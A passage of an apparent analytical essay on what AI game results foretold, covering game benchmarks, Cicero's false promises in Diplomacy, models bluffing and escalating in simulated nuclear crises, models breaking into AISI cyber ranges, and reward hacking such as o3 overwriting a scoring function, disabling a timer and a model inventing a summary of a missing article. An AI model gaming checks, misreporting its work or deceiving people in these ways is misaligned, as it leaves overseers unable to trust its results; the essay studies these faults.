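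The hardest setting still separates general models from the best people, and from programs built only for this game:

| Hardest difficulty | Best general model | Top human players | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 20% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | About 85% | 90% (Amber Eye) |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% (GPT-6 Astra) | About 95% | About 80% (AlphaDefect) |

Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest setting of the original *Slay the Spire*, and the other models won almost none of theirs. A separate study, reported by Fujiwara (2026) in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*, found that models struggled in the later stages at that setting because they were too cautious. A player who avoids dangerous fights early on can miss the rewards needed to survive later ones.

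People have been writing about Slay the Spire for nearly a decade, so the models may have learned good strategy from their training text. Epoch checked this by testing them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra scored 35% on it, which suggests that it was not simply repeating advice about the old game, though the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's.

The specialised programs learned very differently. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a network that began with almost no knowledge of the game and trained by AlphaZero's methods for a month on one desktop computer, playing about 13.8 million games. It examines up to 262,000 positions before each move. *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル* (Kaneko, 2026), an interview about AlphaDefect, reports that the program wins 80% of its games at the sequel's difficulty level 10. The conditions differ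 somewhat from Epoch's, since Amber Eye plays only one of the game's characters and does not have to read the screen. Even so, one person can build a program that plays this game far better than the most capable general models, though it can do nothing else.

### Learning a board game by playing it

Epoch also wanted to know whether a model could get better at a game it didn't know. That ability would matter at work, where a new employee is often poor at a task on the first day and good at it a few months later.

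Epoch chose Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Nearly everything in the game is on cards, so a model that reads pictures badly is at little disadvantage. Epoch uses the opening segment, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Models played the game 10 or 30 times in a row with the rulebook, a list of cards and a map, and Epoch encouraged them to take notes. Epoch counted only the last fifth of the playthroughs. Scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 that one experienced person had reached. Newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher score.

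Most of the points were lost through poor tactics. Damage in this game is called fatigue. It removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |

The last column equals 24 ÷ (fatigue + 1), as you would expect if a player with a 24-card deck also used one card a round in ordinary play. Cutting fatigue from 2.1 to 0.6 therefore nearly doubles the time available for objectives.

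The models also experimented too little. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst, but every model spent at least half of its practice on a single type. When Epoch gave them a guide with an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more specific steps helped more, so the small gain was partly due to the first guide.

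That summer Epoch recruited 15 people to play under conditions similar to the models', including a similar text interface. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for a score of at least 10 and 50% for at least 15. Two dropped out early. The participants varied in experience, but they came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, so they are not a sample of ordinary people.

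Epoch AI also hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, to review the benchmark. According to Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the auditor called the benchmark "extremely well constructed" as a test of play, but thought its set-up might be hiding some of the models' ability to learn. Models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditor wanted Epoch to make the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted.

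Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different interpretations of a low score. The July results showed that models did not learn under those conditions, but not whether they could have learned with more help. Scores also depended on when the software condensed the record of a long task into a summary, which it does to keep the record within what a model can handle. In August, Epoch found that condensing it sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. The gain for GPT-5.5 is nearly three objectives, about as much as the first strategy guide had added.

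Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the benchmark's creators, reports that in September GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let a player avoid most of the work of managing fatigue and planning routes. Earlier models had played it without identifying how much it could do, while the best human participant had exploited it as Astra did.

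Epoch AI called this a legitimate way to play and then banned the card. The ban makes sense because Epoch wanted to measure tactics and planning in general, and a score that depends on one trick is weak evidence of either. Finding the trick was still an achievement, and Epoch plans to keep testing new models both with and without the card, so its results can still show whether they find such tricks.

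Since Astra's release, the leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. The human participants could use the card that Epoch now bars models from using, so the comparison, if anything, favors the humans.

A high score does not prove that a model learned by playing, because it may have been good from the start. Epoch therefore compares two runs:

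learning score = best of two scores after eight practice playthroughs − best of two scores with no practice

At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Epoch had to measure people's learning differently, by comparing their last games with their first. It thinks this may exaggerate how much people learned, so the remaining gap between people and models could be smaller than it looks.

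In July, Epoch reported that practice made no difference and concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning that they are limited by how much a task resembles what they trained on. Fable 5.2 came out in November. Epoch's conclusion was a fair account of the models it had tested but, like Brooks's examples of narrow AI, a poor guide to how long the limit would last.

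### Do game scores follow general ability?

McPheeters compared nine models' StarSkirmish scores with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests into one measure of general ability. The rank correlation was 0.26, where 1 means that both lists put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. Astra ranked first in StarSkirmish but tied for fourth on the index.

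McPheeters concluded that StarSkirmish "barely moves with" the index. That describes these nine models well enough, but nine are too few to support a general conclusion. An approximate 95% interval takes three steps:

1. Convert the correlation to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical: z = ½ ln((1 + 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26)) ≈ 0.27.
2. Find the standard error, which is about 1 ÷ √(9 − 3) ≈ 0.41, and go 1.96 standard errors either way. This gives a range from −0.53 to 1.07.
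3. Convert the two ends back into correlations, which gives about −0.5 to 0.8.

The data are therefore consistent with a strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a moderate negative one. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are independent, but seven of the nine come from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The correlation also depends on the choice of index. Mantell and Stewart give October scores on another index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for five of the nine models. Astra and Opus 5.5 scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol 168, and Argon and Fable 5.1 166. The bottom three of these five in StarSkirmish scored between 37 and 39 in the game. If they count as tied, the rank correlation between StarSkirmish and the ECI is about 0.5. With only five models, that figure is even less certain than 0.26.

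Epoch AI plots models' scores at Earthborne Rangers against the ECI, its index of general ability, with a line showing the score expected at each ECI level. Models above the line play better than their general ability implies. The scores aren't all directly comparable, because Epoch has changed its scoring. Some older scores are averages over the last fifth of a model's playthroughs, while newer ones are the better of two playthroughs. If a model scores 5 and then 9, averaging gives 7, while taking the better score gives 9.

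Astra's jump shows how far performance at a single game can depart from such an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led the ECI at release with 166, only two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and four ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. Neither index gave any reason to expect Astra to start getting perfect scores at a board game that every earlier model had failed at.

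Game scores and general ability rise together over time. The models that beat Slay the Spire at its easiest setting are also better at mathematics and programming than those that struggled with it six months earlier. But this correlation can be strong even if game scores and general ability are barely related among models of the same generation. Similarly, among children aged 3 to 12, taller ones know far more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but height barely helps predict vocabulary within a class of eight-year-olds.

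Some evidence suggests that game play and general ability are linked among models of the same generation. Astra came first at playing Brood War and at writing programs to play it, won the most runs of Slay the Spire at the easiest setting, and made the biggest jump at Earthborne Rangers. These games have little in common, and Astra also shared first place on the ECI in October. A general ability could explain these results, but so could something particular to OpenAI, such as more training on tasks of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also did well, coming second in StarSkirmish and first at the hardest Slay the Spire setting.

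### Why strong models play some games badly

Differences in training are probably the most important explanation. Amber Eye practised one game 13.8 million times, and no company has an obvious reason to give a general model similar practice. Epoch AI thought it plausible that focused training would improve play at Earthborne Rangers and that AI companies had not made it a priority. McPheeters suggests that the general indices have the reverse problem, because companies may have tuned their models to pass the best-known tests, while results on less popular tests still correlate with one another. StarSkirmish results do correlate with results on a set of olympiad programming problems and a collection of unusual machine-learning tasks. But the olympiad solutions and the StarCraft bots are all in C++, so skill at C++ programming could explain part of the correlation.

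Slowness explains much of the models' poor play at Brood War, but it doesn't explain poor play at turn-based games. Poor vision may lower a model's score in Slay the Spire, where the model has to click on the right part of the screen. Poor vision cannot explain the July results at Earthborne Rangers, because Epoch chose a card game and supplied a text tool for finding routes on the map.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, can change a score more than a new generation of models does. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the test's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. According to Willison, the same model scored 99.9% and cost less to run with OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's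 reasoning from one request to the next. Someone who saw only the lower score might have wrongly concluded that Astra lacked some ability the games require, rather than a good record of its own earlier reasoning.

Poor memory probably held models back at Earthborne Rangers too. They repeated the same strategies, as a player might after forgetting why a deck failed. Better notes seem to have helped, since Epoch AI has found that more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice. Extra software may help less. In informal experiments before the July report, Epoch tried some of the companies' own coding harnesses and saw no significant improvement.

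### Many games instead of one

If results depend so much on the particular game, testing models on many games should measure general ability better. In February 2026, Lance Ying and colleagues proposed this with AI GameStore, a platform that uses language models, with human help, to make new versions of popular games. They argued that people have invented games to exercise nearly every human mental ability, so a system that could learn any human game as fast as a person would have something close to human general intelligence. Regularly adding new games would also make it harder for companies to train for the test.

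The statistical side of the argument is sound. Suppose that models' scores at any two games have a correlation of only 0.2, because most of what decides each game is peculiar to that game. The correlation between a model's average over k games and whatever all the games have in common is then

√(0.2k ÷ (1 + 0.2(k − 1)))

This comes to 0.45 for one game, 0.85 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. Over many games, the peculiarities of each one largely cancel out, just as a hundred-question exam measures a student's knowledge better than a single question does.

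Ying and colleagues began by testing seven models on 100 games based on the most popular titles in Apple's App Store and the computer game store Steam. The best model scored less than a tenth of the human average on most of the games. The models had most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. Those models are now several generations old and predate the rapid gains at Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers, so today's models would probably do much better.

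Averaging scores across games cannot remove a weakness that affects every game. If a hundred games all require a player to read a moving picture quickly, a model with slow or poor vision will do badly at all of them, and its average will mostly measure its vision. Testing the model on plain-text versions of the same games, with no time pressure, would show how much of the low score comes from seeing and reacting and how much from thinking.

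## Did game results foresee planning that could cause serious harm?

Someone attacking a company's computer network has to look ahead, guess what other people will do, deceive some of them, pursue one goal for hours or weeks, and choose actions without being given a list of options. Games exercise most of these planning abilities, but no single game exercises them all.

| Game | Looking ahead | Modelling others | Deception | Length | Available actions |
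|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go | Many moves | Assumes a strong opponent | None needed | 80–150 moves | Legal moves only |
| Poker | Up to the end of a hand | Weighs the hands an opponent may hold | Bluffing | A few decisions per hand | Fold, call or bet |
| StarCraft II, Dota 2 | Minutes, largely through learned habits | Opponents and, in Dota, teammates | Feints | Thousands of steps | Very many, but fixed |
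| Simulated dogfight | Seconds | One opponent's flying | Little | Minutes | Aircraft controls |
| Diplomacy | A few turns | Six other players' aims | False promises | Hours or days | Fixed moves, free conversation |

Diplomacy covers the most. Even there, a player can write any message but can only move armies and fleets as the rulebook allows.

### Do game networks look ahead?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five chose their actions without an explicit search, so no one could tell from their games alone whether the systems planned. Researchers have since looked for planning inside other game-playing networks.

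In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. They examined the network that suggests moves without the program's tree search, to find out whether it relies purely on patterns in the current position or also works out what will happen next. Without the search, the network still plays at a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

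In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn has to take it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only to a player who has seen the rook move. If the network looks ahead, it should therefore store information about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this idea on thousands of puzzles in three ways:

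1. They altered one detail of a position, ran the network on the altered version, and copied its internal numbers for a single square into its calculation for the original. Doing this to the square of the future move would typically cut a 50% probability for the right move to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most damaging other square would cut it only to about 37%.
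2. They found a component that passes information from the square of the future move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, would cut 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles.
3. They trained a simple program to read the network's internal numbers. It predicted the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy.

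Jenner and colleagues' result is good evidence that Leela can look ahead, but it does not show how often it does, because they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so a network may do the calculation and still not act on it.

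Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, provides similar evidence. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies parts of a Sokoban-playing neural network that represent the directions it is likely to move in, soon and much later. The network's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it gets extra time to process the first position. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also finds that the network's plans improve with more computation. The network learned a search procedure from reward training alone, which means that a system can plan without being designed to.

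But these planning mechanisms are built around game moves. Among the 360 components of one type in Leela's network, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. These components are useful because each piece always moves in the same way. Someone planning a burglary has no fixed list of possible actions and may not know what a given action will do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports signs of planning in agents playing Sokoban and a small version of Pac-Man, but leaves open whether agents in general would learn to plan in other kinds of setting.

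### Did Cicero deceive people?

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program Meta announced in November 2022. Cicero was strong by human standards but not superhuman. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and, according to Meta, ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

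Cicero used a planner to predict what each player would do and choose its own moves, and a language model to write messages that fit those moves. Filters then tried to remove any message that contradicted the plan. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", because its messages matched the actions it currently intended.

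Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful". Courthouse News reports that this phrase caught the attention of Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2024 Park and his colleagues published an example in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. Cicero then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed the promise.

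Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Suppose Cicero plans to stay out of a border province and tells Italy so. A message from Turkey then changes the planner's calculation, and Cicero takes the province. By Lewis's standard Cicero has not lied, since its message matched its plan when it sent it. But Italy has lost a province by relying on a promise that Cicero was not committed to keeping. The North Sea example is harder to defend, because Cicero made its promise to England after agreeing to the attack. Cicero evidently misled people, and the filters did not reliably prevent it.

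However, in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. They ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that the human players lied more than Cicero did, and lied to it more once they realised it was an AI.

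Cicero is one of the better early warnings from games. It showed that a program able to plan and hold a conversation could make false promises to people even though its designers had tried to keep it honest. But it was a poor guide to how later systems would work, since today's general models use the same network to plan and write.

### From simulated dogfights to test aircraft

In August 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors. The program also favoured head-on gun attacks, which are too dangerous for pilots to practise.

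AI programs moved to real aircraft in less than three years. In December 2022 they flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in California, and by September 2023 they were flying it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A carried safety pilots, and DARPA did not disclose who won.

Of all the game results, the dogfighting result forecast a later military use most directly. This is not surprising, because DARPA chose a task it wanted done and had the programs practise in a simulation of it. Chess and Go programs never had such a close link to a practical job. The forecast was also narrow, because a dogfighting program chooses how to turn and when to shoot over a few minutes, while people decide where the aircraft goes and whom it fights.

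### What Chinese strategists saw in AlphaGo

AlphaGo influenced military thinking much more than its narrowness would suggest. Kania (2017) wrote in *Battlefield Singularity* that the Chinese military's ideas about AI were shaped "not by war but rather by a game". After the Lee Sedol match, the People's Liberation Army held high-level seminars on what it meant. Influential strategists concluded that AI could do the kind of complex analysis that war requires and play an integral role in command. One commentary compared the Go board to a battlefield.

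Some Chinese writers went further and expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting becomes too fast for human minds to follow (Kania, 2017, *AlphaGo and Beyond*). Keeping a person involved in every decision would then be a disadvantage, and machines would have to take over more of the command. Others warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should choose its uses carefully.

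The public record since then shows growing use of AI, but no such transfer of command. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keywords to search more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper. The number of articles stating that human commanders keep final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Total coverage of AI grew almost as fast, so the newspaper has kept to this position without giving it much more prominence. Its articles show what the PLA is willing to endorse, which may differ from what the PLA does.

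Procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA does. Lim cites researchers who studied thousands of its purchase requests and found that it was building prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. They suggested that China's leaders might use AI advice to compensate for officers they do not trust. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a policy brief, describes AI-enabled command as far off, with obstacles that include unreliable systems and a lack of trustworthy data.

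Lim's account of the data problem also shows where the comparison with Go fails. AlphaGo always received the true position of every stone, but a military decision system depends partly on reports from officers. An officer who has seen superiors purged may exaggerate a unit's readiness, and the system will then overestimate the army's strength when it plans. The strategists who took AlphaGo's win as a turning point were drawing a conclusion about war from a game that has no false reports and so could not have revealed this problem.

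### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models can now play the commander in a wargame without special training. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and secretly chose what it would actually do. It had 30 options, from surrender to full nuclear war.

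| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes made the model's chosen action more extreme to represent accidents.

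The models' deception was better organised than Cicero's. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis had turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and won none of them, but it won 75% of games with a deadline. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack based on GPT-5.2's record of backing down, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign on the final turn.

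Several features of the design make these results less alarming. The models had to make an announcement and choose a separate secret action, which invites bluffing, and they were told to analyse their opponents. Every game also had a winner, so a model had good reason to treat a concession as a loss, which may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground. In a real crisis, both sides can gain by avoiding a war. No humans played the same 21 games for comparison, although Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the US and China.

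*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Like the older game results, all such studies may not predict behavior outside the test, because a model that launches missiles in a written scenario may be role-playing. They still show that one general model can combine forecasting an opponent, managing a reputation and deceiving, whereas Libratus could bluff only in poker.

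### Breaking into a simulated company

The clearest measurements of dangerous planning come from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Unlike a game program, the model can run any command, write its own tools and try approaches the designers never considered.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which models industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last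 Ones, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. The model started without a password and had to gain control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

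| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve successes in a row make a true success rate much below 78% unlikely, though they do not prove that the model always succeeds. At a rate of 78%, the chance of such a streak would be 0.78¹², or about 5%.

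AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not apply to the versions available to the public. The network had automatic protection software but no staff or AI watching for and responding to intruders. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a mistake in the router's settings also gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and skip breaking into its outer machines. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons.

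Even with these advantages, the models had to plan over many hours in an open setting. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI regards the results as a minimum because a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. A separate test by the security company Irregular supports these results. It measures whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish and recover from setbacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, gives an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other Irregular tests, however, neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

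### Could anyone have predicted this from games?

Game results refuted several reasons for thinking that machines could never plan dangerously. AlphaGo showed that a machine could out-plan a leading expert in a contest too complex to calculate fully. Libratus showed that a program could bluff without understanding its opponents' minds. OpenAI Five learned actions whose benefits came minutes later, and Cicero made and broke alliances in ordinary language. Anyone who had thought any of these abilities uniquely human had good reason to become more worried, years before a model broke into a realistic network.

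But these were separate programs, each with some of the abilities, and none could have attempted Zero Energy. The wins also provided no way to estimate when one system would combine the abilities. December 2026 came more than 29 years after Deep Blue's match, nearly 11 after AlphaGo's and four after Cicero's announcement. Anyone who predicted serious harm soon after each win would have been wrong several times before a prediction came true.

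Game results were not much better at predicting which systems would do it. Brown and Sandholm chose a good field when they named cybersecurity as a use for Libratus's techniques, but the models that broke into Zero Energy are general language models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly emerges from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without explicit training for it. Someone looking for early signs of that skill in 2019 would have learned more from whether language models could write working code than from the StarCraft rankings.

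Direct tests of hacking have been a better guide than game results, though they too have led people to underestimate the pace of progress. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. Three months later it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. The UK's AI minister said that nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). These forecasts were wrong by months, and AISI could correct its estimates as new results came in, whereas game wins gave forecasters no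 trend in hacking ability to correct.

Game results still provide evidence about planning against an active opponent, which Zero Energy does not test. Kasparov, Lee Sedol and the poker professionals tried to work out what the machine was doing and stop it, while nobody defended AISI's simulated company. In April AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. To succeed on those ranges, a model would have to plan in an open setting against an opponent who was also planning.

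## Did faults first seen in game-playing systems recur in general models?

Game results were a poor guide to when AI could do serious harm. But some researchers used games to study how AI systems fail, and they expected more capable systems to fail in the same ways. There is now enough evidence to check this for two of the faults they found: earning a high score without doing the task, and losing to weak opponents despite being very strong on average.

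### Points without the task

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

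By 2020 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind had collected around 60 such cases. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses the first two cases below, and the third comes from Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*.

| Task | Intended goal | What earned the reward | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking Lego | Put a red block on top of a blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | Flipped the red block over |
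| Grasping with a robot hand | Take hold of an object | Approval from a person watching through a camera | Put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be grasping it |
| The video game Q*bert | Play through the levels | Points | Lured an enemy off a cliff, earned an extra life, and repeated this forever |

OpenAI warned that people often have to reward something easy to measure instead of what they want, and that this can lead to dangerous actions. It suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations or feedback, or training them on many similar games so that they would acquire some "common sense" about what a game is for.

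Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to get harder as systems became more capable, because a strong system can find loopholes that a weak one misses. They also expected it to occur outside simulations, where an agent might exploit software bugs that its designers had never considered. In their most extreme example, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward.

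If agents game their rewards because they don't understand what people want, better understanding should fix the fault, but if they do it because they are good at finding whatever earns the reward, greater ability should make it worse. Language models can help distinguish between these explanations because they can usually describe what the designer of a task wanted.

### The same fault in language models

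METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tasks in programming and AI research. One was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. It also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always gave a perfect score. That is close to the tampering Krakovna and colleagues had described, although o3 received no reward for its test scores.

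METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, or because the tasks were harder.

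The boat agent had no way of knowing that people race boats to reach the finish. By contrast, when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR admits that the scenario was somewhat contrived, so the model may not have believed it. People who had tried METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

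In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested more models in eight settings. In the coding settings, a model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which the researchers had altered to expect a wrong answer. The model had three attempts, could see which tests it had failed, and could decline to submit anything. A correct program would fail the altered test, so a model that passed every test had probably written code specifically to pass the altered one.

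In another setting, a model had to complete several short tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring program, which checked only the format of the answers, and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

Every leading model the researchers tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least. The researchers also compared four pairs of models, in which developers had made the second by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43% in the others. That fits the training, which included many coding problems with automatic checks.

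Some of the increase may reflect greater ability more than a greater inclination to cheat, because the first model in a pair sometimes made too little progress to have the chance. That would still support Krakovna and colleagues' prediction, which was based on ability.

Simple instructions helped in some settings. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented answers fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for the others. Forbidding the specific trick nearly eliminated false reports in a sales task but helped less with coding. Developers can only forbid tricks they have thought of, so such instructions would probably help less in ordinary use.

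The leading models in both sets of tests date from 2025. GPT-6 Astra's attempt to take a human-written StarCraft bot shows that the fault has not disappeared since then, but a single incident does not show how common it is.

The closest repeat of the boat race comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026). They gave language models text versions of nine tiny games that researchers had designed in 2017, each to represent a safety problem. One was a boat race on a grid, where stepping onto arrow tiles earns points and the intended goal is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto one arrow tile and back, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

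Neither model had been told the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its lap-completion score rose from −9 to 22, more than half of the way to the 48 that the Thinking model scored without being told. Much of the failure therefore came from not knowing the goal, as it had for the original boat, but the Instruct model still scored lower than the Thinking model after being told.

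### How a weak player beat KataGo

The second fault concerns KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it:

1. The attacker started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo.
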